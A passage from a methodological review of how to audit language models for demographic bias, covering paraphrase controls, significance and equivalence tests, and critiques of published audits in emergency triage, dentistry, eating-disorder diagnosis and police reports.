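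The paraphrase and the attribute swap must change a similar amount of text, because heavier paraphrasing flips more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B on a question about self-management at home rose from 6% to 14%. If a one-word swap were compared with a paraphrase that rewrote half the note, the swap's effect would look small even if the attribute mattered.

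Each note now has three versions: the original xᵢ, the swapped version xᵢ′ and the control xᵢ″. The analyst computes how far each edit moved the class distribution, with d standing for the Kullback-Leibler or Jensen-Shannon divergence, and subtracts:

Dᵢ = d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ, xᵢ″).

A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average of Dᵢ is above zero. Suppose 100 notes have an average difference of 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error is 0.003, so t is 1.33 and p is about 0.09, which is not enough to conclude that the swap moved the outputs further than the paraphrase did. Pairing the versions helps because the output for a borderline note tends to change a lot after any edit, and the subtraction removes much of the change that both edits cause.

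For the flip rate and other measures computed over a whole dataset, Yang and colleagues use a *bootstrap*. They create 1,000 samples, each by drawing n notes at random from the original n with replacement, so a note can appear more than once or not at all. They include all three versions of each drawn note. For each sample, they subtract the flip rate after the control from the flip rate after the swap. The p-value is the share of samples in which this difference is zero or negative.

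An audit with several questions, edits and measures also needs a correction for multiple testing. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The *Bonferroni correction*, which Yang and colleagues use, divides the level by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. This strictness makes real effects easier to miss. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

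p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 k/m,

and accepts it along with all smaller ones, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5% or less when the tests are independent. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, applied it to their 36 comparisons of names. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which reports 1,386 comparisons, some correction was indispensable, since about 69 would have reached the 5% level by chance alone.

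Finally, the procedure itself needs testing. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama 3.1 models they tested changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. None of the five measures showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase on the larger model, and only one did on the smaller model, just crossing the 5% level.

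The positive control is an easy test, because a method that detects an effect on almost every answer may still miss a small one. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a more informative version by planting disparities of known sizes in models' triage rankings and trying to recover them. They estimated the disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19, but could not distinguish their estimates for 0.10 and 0.05 from zero.

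### Three audits with a control added

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares language models with clinicians on patient descriptions that differ in gender, tone or format, and reports that gender and tone influenced the models more than the clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 descriptions, drawn from health questions on Reddit and GPT-4-generated summaries of cancer patients. Two Llama 3.1 models decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a resource such as a laboratory test. There were 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three decisions, five measures and two models.

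Only five tests remained significant against the matched paraphrase, all of them on the smaller model with a "colourful" tone (exclamations and words such as "really"). Swapping or removing the patient's gender never had a significant effect.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler control, which added a fixed opening sentence saying that a family member had come to the appointment. The table gives the excess flip rate of each edit over the two controls, in percentage points, for the smaller model's decisions about managing at home.

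| Edit | Over matched paraphrase | Over fixed sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender swapped | 0 | +2 |
| Gender removed | −2 | −1 |
| Uncertain tone | 0 | +12 |
| Colourful tone | +17 | +26 |

An auditor who used only the fixed sentence would have attributed a large effect to the uncertain tone. But the tone edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, whereas the fixed sentence added only a few. For edits that altered more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 matched paraphrases came within tolerance, and the rest changed too little. This makes the null result for uncertain tone more convincing and the positive result for colourful tone somewhat less so. The controls for the gender edits matched in 98% of cases.

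The second audit, DiscrimEval, consists of yes/no decisions about people whose age, race and gender are stated in the text, such as whether to grant a request. Yang and colleagues compared 14 changed profiles with that of a 60-year-old white man across 70 scenarios. Changing his race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" on Llama 3.1 70B by an average of 1.00, which almost triples the odds. Yet none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on either model. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would also have found none of them significant, even using the smallest of each profile's five p-values, so the strict correction does not explain the result. The original audit tested a different model, Claude 2.0, so the new result does not contradict it.

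The third dataset, Q-Pain, contains 50 descriptions of patients in pain. Its original study found that GPT-2 Large denied treatment to some groups more readily than to others. Yang and colleagues repeated the 28 comparisons between eight combinations of race and gender. Five were significant after correction, and in three of those the model was more likely to deny treatment to Asian men. In four of the five, paraphrasing one group's descriptions also changed the probability of denial significantly. Yang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that race caused the differences.

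That inference is weaker than the others. Two edits can both have significant effects even if one effect is much larger or the effects go in opposite directions. A direct test has to compare the two effects. Yang and colleagues did this in a separate analysis that compared Black and Asian men with white men, using GPT-2 Large and two Qwen3 models. None of the six comparisons with a matched paraphrase showed a significantly higher tendency to deny treatment to the non-white patients.

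### Why sampling noise is too weak a comparison

As a simpler safeguard, many audits run the unchanged text several times and check whether the swap changes more answers than repetition does. Repetition alone can change a considerable share of answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs.

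If the shift from a swap does not exceed this noise, it gives no evidence of an effect. A larger shift shows only that the two texts have different class distributions, which a harmless paraphrase can also cause. With enough samples, the noise in the estimated distributions shrinks towards zero, and even the slightest sensitivity to wording becomes statistically significant. If the analyst reads the probabilities directly, there is almost no noise to exceed.

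Yang and colleagues made this comparison on the MedPerturb cases, sampling ten answers per prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 showed shifts larger than the sampling noise, including two gender swaps on the 70-billion-parameter model. Twelve of those 14 failed the paraphrase test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that general sensitivity to wording does not explain the whole drop. The noise test checks whether two sets of sampled answers differ at all, whereas the paraphrase test uses other measures and requires one divergence to exceed another on average, which is harder.

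The same limitation affects *EQUITRIAGE*. Gemini flipped far more often on swapped pairs than on identical ones, but it might also have flipped on many harmless paraphrases. Its flips went against women more often than men, which is better evidence that gender had an effect.

### Objections to the paraphrase test

A paraphrase may change the meaning. "Fairly intense" could suggest worse pain than "somewhat intense", and a triage model might be right to shift its probabilities in response. The control shift vᵢ then includes a real clinical difference, so a gender effect has to be larger than it should to count as significant. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their null results as a failure to distinguish the swap from a paraphrase, not as proof that gender has no effect.

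Matching the number of tokens cannot solve this problem, because a single token can be the patient's sex, the severity of a symptom or the word "not". Clinicians should therefore check the control edits as carefully as the swaps. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, gives a good example. Three people rated each of 250 pairs of texts on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. All average ratings were within 0.06 of 3, and a formal test confirmed that they were within 0.30.

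A control that resembles the swap more closely is often better than a paraphrase. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same place in a sentence. Averaged over five models, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, changed by +0.025 for "White", +0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing". Both demographic words changed the score more than "standing" did, but one irrelevant word is a small sample. For names, a natural control is another name from the same group, which Vohra and Ravikiran used in their rankings.

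Another weakness is the small number of cases. Suppose a paraphrase flips 8% of answers and the two edits flip answers independently. With 100 notes, a swap would have to flip about 18 percentage points more than the paraphrase for a corrected test to detect the difference 80% of the time. The larger model's 1.4-point excess on MedQA would be too small to detect in such a sample. Even with the divergences, 100 notes are too few to rule out small effects.

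The MedPerturb researchers do not seem to have replied in print to Yang and colleagues, but their next study addresses the worry that an edit might change the clinical picture. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,232 patient descriptions and had three physicians judge each of 2,454 of them. They kept only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points, averaged over two gender edits and two tone edits, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8.

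This is good evidence that some models change their advice where doctors would not. But the physicians appear stable partly because the researchers dropped the cases in which the physicians' majority answer had changed. The study also had no paraphrase control, so it cannot show whether the models were responding to gender or tone in particular or would respond to any rewriting. GPT-4o started at 92% accuracy, so random flips alone would lower its score, because most of its answers could only change from right to wrong.

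### Signed tests

The divergences ignore direction, so a test based on them can miss a small effect that always runs the same way. Suppose that changing "man" to "woman" moves the log-odds of ESI level 2 by −0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across notes. Paraphrases move them by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical shift (the root of the mean square) is then 0.36 for the swap and 0.50 for the paraphrase, and an unsigned test finds no excess. A *signed test* compares the averages instead. With 100 notes and independent shifts, the standard error of the difference is

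√((0.3² + 0.5²)/100) = 0.058,

so a difference of −0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero.

Such an effect can matter more than the larger, random one. Rewording helps some patients and harms others without consistently disadvantaging any group, whereas the swap disadvantages women in particular. If women's log-odds are normally distributed around the hospital's threshold with a standard deviation of 2, a shift of −0.2 moves about 4% of them from above the threshold to below it.

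Measuring the direction of a shift can distinguish edits that change a model's answers about equally often. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited patients' messages in nine ways and gave them to four models. Swapping the patient's gender changed advice about self-management in 7.8% of cases, and adding typing errors changed it in 7.0%. But on a signed measure of how much the edit reduced care, the gender swap scored 5.15 percentage points and the typing errors 0.96.

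The contrast is less striking next to the other edits, because extra spaces and exclamation marks each reduced care by about 3.5 points, and the margins of error are wide. Some of the difference may also come from the rewriting, since a language model swapped the gender while a program inserted the typing errors. A shift in one direction therefore does not prove that gender had an effect, because an irrelevant edit can also push a model one way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 47 of 68 classified changes in MedGemma's answers after a demographic prefix were towards more aggressive care. Without an irrelevant prefix for comparison, it is hard to know whether the demographic information mattered.

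The best protection against such drift is to make the swap in both directions, as in the biography experiment. In the Q-Pain analysis, Yang and colleagues only changed white patients into Black or Asian ones, and tested only whether this made the model less likely to treat them. For Black patients, GPT-2 Large's log-odds of treating instead rose by 0.117 relative to the paraphrase. The p-value was 0.999, so a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.001. Relative to the fixed sentence, however, the increase was only 0.034 and not significant in either direction. The most likely explanation is that the paraphrases themselves made the model less likely to treat. Swapping in both directions would have cancelled this drift.

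A related objection applies to the DiscrimEval result, for which Yang and colleagues used only unsigned tests, reasoning that each profile was compared with a fixed reference and not swapped in two opposing directions. Yet all six changes of race or gender raised the log-odds of "yes" on both models, by 0.15 to 1.00. A test of the average signed difference from the paraphrase, like the one they ran on Q-Pain, might have detected an effect that the unsigned tests did not.

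Another way to look for direction is to push a model towards each of two groups in turn. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added a sentence favouring one option or the other to prompts about moral choices, including triage. In 44.4% of the triage conditions where the models had shown no detectable preference, their responses to the opposing sentences were significantly asymmetrical. The researchers also tested irrelevant sentences with similar grammar, and the choices moved at least five times as far as they did on repeats of the original prompts.

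The result should include the shift's size in meaningful units as well as its direction. One common measure, the paired Cohen's d, divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that d is therefore large when a model's predictions shift by the same small amount for everyone. An analyst who reports d should also report the average shift in probability or log-odds.

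### Equivalence tests

A non-significant result may mean that the attribute has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. An *equivalence test* can distinguish these cases. The analyst first chooses a margin δ, the largest shift that would be too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true shift is −δ or lower and one against the hypothesis that it is +δ or higher. If the tests reject both hypotheses, the analyst can conclude that the shift lies within the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

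Suppose a swap changes the average probability of level 2 by −0.01 and the margin is 0.03. With a standard error of 0.01, the 90% interval runs from −0.026 to +0.006, so the shift is equivalent to zero for this audit. With a standard error of 0.03, the interval runs from −0.059 to +0.039, so the result is neither significant nor equivalent to zero, and the analyst needs more notes.

The two kinds of test can also both succeed. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, added emotional stories to medical, lending and education cases with clear rules for the correct decision. As a control, they used neutral passages of nearly the same length. Across eight models, the stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% interval, −1.7 to +1.4), well within their margin of 3 points. In a further test on immigration cases, the change was +0.8 points, which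 was statistically detectable but still within the margin.

The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of margin. Chun and Elkins defend theirs partly by pointing out that nurses disagree about roughly 5% of triage classifications. This is a questionable standard for an audit of bias, since disagreement between nurses may be random while a shift against women is not. In a hospital that sees 25,000 women a year, a shift of 3 percentage points would change the decision for 750 of them. Clinicians should set the margin for triage by considering the consequences of delaying a given number of patients.

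Vohra and Ravikiran took their equivalence margins from an earlier audit that found models rated Black applicants for charitable aid 0.090 points higher than white applicants and ranked Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower than white applicants. When five current models rated job applications, those with Black names scored 0.047 points higher, and the equivalence test put the effect below 0.084. This rules out an advantage as large as the one in the audit, but not a smaller one that an employer might still care about. For triage rankings, the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.232 positions, so its failure to find a significant penalty is inconclusive.

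Analysts sometimes avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. It is approximately

|estimated shift| + 1.645 × standard error,

or 0.026 in the example with the smaller standard error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) rightly warns that such a figure only excludes larger effects. Whether 0.026 is negligible remains a separate judgment, which is easier to make honestly before seeing the result.

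An equivalence test on the average can also miss opposite effects on different patients, so Chun and Elkins also counted how often decisions changed. They changed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, 88 times in the applicant's favour and 106 times against, which is consistent with random variation. Results for individual models were less uniform, and the interval for Mistral-7B extended to −4.5 points, outside the equivalence margin.

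*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested 24 configurations of 17 models on the Q-Pain cases and six others, and found no difference between patients that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The audit supports a firm conclusion about pain ratings but not about opioid decisions. All differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and in 237 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases they were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. For opioid decisions, the first of the paper's two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

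Establishing equivalence usually takes more cases than analysts expect. If the shifts of individual notes have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the margin is 0.03, a study of 100 notes would establish equivalence only about 28% of the time, even if the true average shift were zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 215 notes.

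## Findings in medicine, policing and other high-stakes uses

Most applied audits record only the class the model chose, and few include a control edit. Their results are therefore most informative when the chosen class changes mainly in one direction.

### Race and sex in emergency triage

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, looked for combined effects of sex and race. They used a small public sample of MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency visits to the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each of 190 patients, they wrote 12 versions of the record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and kept the clinical details the same. Seven models then assigned ESI levels to the resulting 2,280 profiles at temperature zero.

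The table shows the groups with the most and least urgent average level for each model.

| Model | Patients | Most urgent group | Least urgent group | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 190 | American Indian and Native Hawaiian men, 2.46 | White men, 2.52 | 0.06 |
| o3-mini | 190 | Native Hawaiian women, 2.84 | Native Hawaiian men, 2.91 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 | Hispanic men, 2.81 | Black men, 2.90 | 0.08 |
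| GPT-4o | 44 | Hispanic men, 2.89 | American Indian men and women, 3.18 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42 | Black women, 2.52 | Asian and White men, 3.10 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | Native Hawaiian women, 2.17 | American Indian men, 2.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | Native Hawaiian women, 2.38 | White men, 3.05 | 0.66 |

The patient numbers are inferred from the averages. An average of whole-number levels over 190 patients must be a multiple of 1/190, and several of the printed averages for the two GPT-4o models and the two Claude models are not. Those averages fit the smaller patient numbers in the table, perhaps because these models did not return a usable level for every version. All the large gaps therefore seem to come from results that cover only some of the patients, while the three models with apparently complete data treated the groups almost alike.

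Lee and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that every model was biased and that all of them gave White men the lowest priority. Neither Gemini nor o3-mini had a significant effect after correction for multiple testing, and White men had the least urgent average in only three of the seven models, once in a tie. GPT-4o-mini and the two Claude models rated women as more urgent than men by 0.11 to 0.27 of a level. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o-mini's largest gap from 0.66 to 0.23.

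The study recorded only answers and had no control edit. The missing control matters most for the Native Hawaiian label, which is rare in medical text. A model that raises the urgency in response to any unusual phrase would give the same result. Testing an equally rare but irrelevant label would have helped rule this out.

Many developers now propose having several models discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that the team will correct its members' errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether such discussion also corrects an effect of race. They took 120 cases from the full MIMIC-IV-ED database and wrote versions of each that differed only in the race label. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, all given the same version of a case. The copies first answered independently, then revised their answers in two rounds after reading those of some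 or all of the others. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. Wang and colleagues tested five model families and four team arrangements: a fully connected group, a ring, a chain, and a hub that relays the answers.

Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" altered the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some of these changes must be noise, but noise is a much less plausible explanation for why each model's changes went mostly in one direction. In Llama, the Black version was rated more urgent in 99 of the changed pairs and the White version in 11. The most balanced model, Phi-4, had 63 changes in one direction and 26 in the other.

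After discussion, the average decision was still more urgent for Black patients in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for Black patients, and the other three showed no difference. The effect was small, ranging from 0.019 to 0.069 of an ESI level.

They also conclude that every model has some arrangement that amplifies the effect, but the evidence for this is weak. The copies give their first answers before reading anything from each other, so the arrangement cannot influence those answers. For Mistral, the gap in first answers still ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements, so chance alone produces differences as large as the supposed amplification. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion, equivalent to one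 Black patient in 23 moving up a level, so discussion seems to have left the effect unchanged.

Attempts to correct the final decision also failed. Telling the final step to be fair, or removing every mention of race from the answers it received, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02. The five copies' proposed levels already reflected the label, so deleting the word afterwards did not remove its effect. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues had the copies explain their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations they examined from pairs with different final levels mentioned race.

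The researchers' own remedy gives each of five copies of the model a version of the patient's text with a different racial label. Letting the copies read each other's answers reduced the difference between the one that saw "Black" and the one that saw "White" by 67% to 94%. But the five copies together make only one decision per patient, so there is no pair of decisions to compare, and the reduction measures how much the copies agree with each other. Removing the race label from every copy's text also removes the gap, and was about as accurate in their tests. Where race has no bearing on the decision, removing the label is more sensible, although the rest of the text may still contain clues to the patient's race.

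*Disparity Laundering* is better controlled than most audits because it includes repeated runs and a version with no label. However, it doesn't test a harmless change of wording, and it recorded only levels. Results shifted in the same direction across five model families, which is good evidence that the label had an effect. It is not good evidence that the label acted through race rather than through how often "Black" appears in descriptions of serious cases.

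A single case can produce a far larger effect. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and varied only age and gender. Each of three models received each version 30 times. This repetition gives estimated probabilities instead of single answers. For young patients, the share of runs that sent the patient to the emergency room was:

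| Model | Man | Woman | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% | −23.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% | −90.0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% | −60.0 points |

The difference disappeared at age 65 in all three models. Wong attributes the difference to the diagnosis. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mainly affects women of childbearing age, and to send them to an ordinary appointment. For men, they gave a general diagnosis of raised pressure and listed a tumour or other mass as a possible cause. They rated the severity similarly for both, at 7 to 9 out of 10.

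Part of this shift has a medical basis, since sex changes the probability of that diagnosis. But that doesn't mean women can wait, because a likely explanation doesn't rule out a mass, and urgency depends on the worst plausible cause as well as the most likely one. Wong reasonably argues that a triage system should assess urgency separately from the diagnosis. Sampling noise cannot explain the gaps for Claude and GPT. However, all 30 runs use one patient's description, so the study shows how large an effect can be in a case chosen for its link to gender. It doesn't measure how often such effects occur.

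### Circumstances and stigma

A triage note also contains details that suggest a patient's social position without stating it. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 such details, including insurance, housing, employment and past visits, each with a favourable and an unfavourable wording. The note's first sentence might describe the patient as privately insured, or as uninsured and having put off care because of the cost. GPT-4o-mini assigned an ESI level to about 220 MIMIC records with the favourable sentence, with the unfavourable one, and with neither.

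For about three quarters of the details, the two wordings led to significantly different average levels. Some other details moved the level in the same direction with both wordings. Zhang infers that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. A simpler possibility is that adding almost any sentence to the start of the note has this effect. Adding a neutral sentence would have tested this, but the study compared each wording only with the unaltered note.

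Comparing favourable with unfavourable wordings avoids that problem, since both add a sentence. However, although Zhang removed medical information from the sentences, some remained. A patient who left hospital within the past two weeks may have a complication, and one who delayed care may have a more advanced illness. The two sentences about transport differ in timing as well as vehicle, because the patient in the private car recognised the symptoms promptly and the one in the ambulance had been delayed. Such differences may justify a different triage level, so the results show that the model uses these details but do not show that it is wrong to use them.

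Zhang observes that a model can favor one racial group even if it ignores race completely, because other details are unevenly distributed between groups. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to arrive by ambulance. A model that treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity will therefore tend to give White patients higher priority. Swapping "White" and "Black" would not detect this, because it leaves the means of arrival unchanged.

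An auditor needs to know what happened to the patients to decide whether such a shift harms anyone. A study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, used this information. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the researchers used records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel to pair patients who had seemed similarly ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose whom to treat first. In well over half of cases with neutral records, they picked the patient who later deteriorated. The researchers then added details about age, mental health, drug use or past visits and had the models choose again.

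*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study that made 221,556 comparisons using 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor shifted the choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this effect appeared in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused the same shift in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Stigmatising wording caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more of these harmful changes than neutral wording. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

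This is stronger evidence of harm than a flip rate alone, because the patient who lost priority was the one who became seriously ill. The weak effects of race, language and insurance suggest that adding text does not by itself push a patient down the queue. The gap between neutral and stigmatising wording is harder to interpret. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These phrases describe different medical states, so the model may have responded to the facts as well as to the stigma.

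The reported figures also describe choices rather than probabilities, and the 9.4% and 9.5% are the largest values found for those details. An added detail might also turn some wrong choices into right ones, so a hospital would need to know the net change as well as the number of harmful changes. The method is still worth copying wherever outcome records exist.

### Dental X-rays

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* is the largest clinical audit with a useful control. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave three models 705 panoramic dental X-rays with the same short medical history, and ran each image with ten combinations of race and sex. The models returned recommendations and rated their confidence in the diagnosis from 0 to 100. The models stated these ratings as part of their answers, so the ratings have the weaknesses described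 earlier for stated probabilities, as opposed to those calculated from tokens.

Saravi and colleagues also ran two versions with no demographic information. One had race and sex fields filled in as "Not stated", and the other had no such fields. Comparing the two shows how often the models changed their answers when the edit added no information about the patient. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of images for which the answer differed between these two versions. The second is the share of comparisons in which the answer changed when a race and sex replaced "Not stated".

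| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invasiveness of treatment | 5.2%, 3.8% | 11.1%, 8.2% | 2.3%, 1.9% |
| Prognosis | 6.0%, 4.6% | 0.6%, 0.6% | 5.2%, 6.2% |
| Stated confidence | 6.5%, 5.0% | 52.3%, 45.6% | 9.2%, 9.7% |

In most cells, removing two empty fields changed the answer at least as often as adding a race and sex. GPT-5.4's confidence changed in 45.6% of the demographic comparisons, but it also changed for 52.3% of images when neither version contained demographic information. These rates are therefore not evidence of sensitivity to race or sex, although Saravi and colleagues present them as such.

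Their comparisons between groups are more convincing because every version compared has both fields filled in. On a five-point scale, Claude's prognosis was 0.055 of a category worse for Black patients than for White patients, and 0.029 better for Asian patients. GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients (0.052 of a category), as Gemini did for Black patients (0.026). These differences were all statistically significant. Claude gave women a better prognosis than men, while Gemini gave them a slightly worse one. Race and sex did not interact significantly.

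The choice of model affected the recommended treatment far more than the race in the patient's record did. When given no demographic information, Claude recommended root canal or similar treatment for 97.3% of the X-rays, while Gemini recommended pulling one or more teeth for 89.8% of the same images. Saravi and colleagues had no expert treatment decisions for comparison, so they could not tell which model was more accurate.

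### Eating disorders and exam questions

Two other clinical audits report much larger numbers, but both have faults that limit what we can conclude from them. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short patient descriptions. Half were clear cases of anorexia nervosa and half were ambiguous. A heading gave the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and whether they lived in a city. Ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4, each named one diagnosis per description.

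Nearly every model diagnosed anorexia in the clear cases, regardless of the heading. In the ambiguous cases, 71% of Latine patients and 62% of Black patients received a diagnosis of major depression, compared with 24.8% of White patients. The percentage for Latine patients is less than three times that for White patients. McCalla and colleagues write that Latine patients were "over 9 times more likely" to receive the diagnosis, which treats an odds ratio of 9.57 as a ratio of probabilities.

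The results by gender raise a more serious doubt. None of the 720 answers about White women was a diagnosis of depression. Since White men and women appeared equally often, about half of the White men must have received one. The published regression shows that Black men had roughly half the odds of White men. For the overall figure for Black patients to reach 62%, about nine in ten Black women must have received a diagnosis of depression. The overall result therefore combines two opposite effects, with the diagnosis moderately less likely for Black men than for White men but far more likely for Black women than for White women.

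One of the models diagnosed depression in 62% of all ambiguous descriptions but never in a description of a White woman. This pattern is possible but suspicious. The first thing to check is whether the clinical text was identical for every group, as the design intended. McCalla and colleagues reran some of the descriptions at a temperature of zero and found 97.5% agreement, so random sampling is not the explanation. They did not test the effect of a harmless change to the heading.

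*Disparity Laundering* and the dental audit found much smaller effects with newer or better-controlled tests. Relying on the odds ratios for eating disorders would be unwise until someone repeats the study.

The prefix experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* has a simpler flaw, because its prefixes did not always fit the questions. Each prefix was a sentence giving the patient's race, sex and age, placed before one of 150 medical exam questions. Across six models and six prefixes, this changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. The rate was lowest for MedGemma 27B, at 16.0%. When a question did not begin with an age, the prefix gave the age as 45, so it could describe a middle-aged adult just before a question about a newborn. In one printed example, a "45-year-old Black male" precedes a question about the statistics of a drug trial, which has no patient.

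The researchers fairly call the experiment a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention. In Yang and colleagues' test on the same collection of questions, a harmless paraphrase alone changed about 14% of one model's answers, so a rate of 20.3% is weak evidence of a demographic effect. In the stress test, the researchers also ran each question ten times, which could have shown how often the answers change with no edit.

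### Police narratives

In policing, the best-known test found almost no effect. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) used reports that Boston police officers wrote after stopping or observing people. The models labelled the reports "positive", "inconclusive" or "negative" for evidence of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness.

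Relins and colleagues tested for bias by writing 15 versions of each of 100 reports, varying the person's sex and race. They analysed the labels with mixed-effects models, which are regressions that here account for the shared content of each report's versions. Sex and race had minimal influence on the labels beyond what chance would produce.

This result may be due to the task as much as to the models. One of the reports states that the woman "has a drinking problem and is homeless", and the correct labels would be the same whatever her race. The researchers had also refined their prompts to require unmistakable evidence for a positive label, and the models could label doubtful cases "inconclusive". Stereotypes could more easily influence a system that had to predict whether someone posed a danger. The audit of police dispatch described at the beginning found its strongest effects in unclear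 cases of this kind.

Relins and colleagues recorded labels rather than token probabilities, but they repeated prompts to see how much the labels varied. They recommend that people review the reports on which repeated answers disagree, which is a sensible safeguard for an attribute that matters only in borderline cases. A first version of the paper appeared in December 2024, so their models are now at least two years old, and the result should not reassure a police force that uses a newer model.

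### Where the studies agree and conflict

None of these studies reports shifts in token probabilities or uses a paraphrase matched to the size of the swap, though some come closer to doing so than others.

| Study | Recorded | Closest thing to a control | Main direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | Answers | None | Women more urgent in three of seven models |
| Wang and colleagues | Answers from repeated runs | Version without race | Black patients slightly more urgent |
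| Wong | 30 answers per version | Version without gender | Young women less urgent |
| Zhang | Answers | Opposite wording | Depends on the detail |
| UT Southwestern | Choices between two patients | Neutral wording | Frequent visitors and psychiatric patients less urgent |
| Saravi and colleagues | Answers and stated confidence | Two versions without race or sex | Small and different for each model |
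| McCalla and colleagues | Answers | Rerun at another temperature | Large but irregular |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Answers | None | Unclear |
| Relins and colleagues | Answers | Repeated prompts | Almost none |

The triage studies agree on race more closely than their headlines suggest. In Lee and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B, for which the data seem complete, rated Black patients 0.03 to 0.04 of a level more urgent than White patients of the same sex. The gap for Llama in Wang and colleagues' study was about 0.05. Human triage shows the opposite pattern, according to a study that Zhang cites, in which nurses underestimated the urgency of Black men more often than that of White women. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but nobody has tested this. An association in medical text between the word "Black" and severe illness would explain the gap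 equally well.

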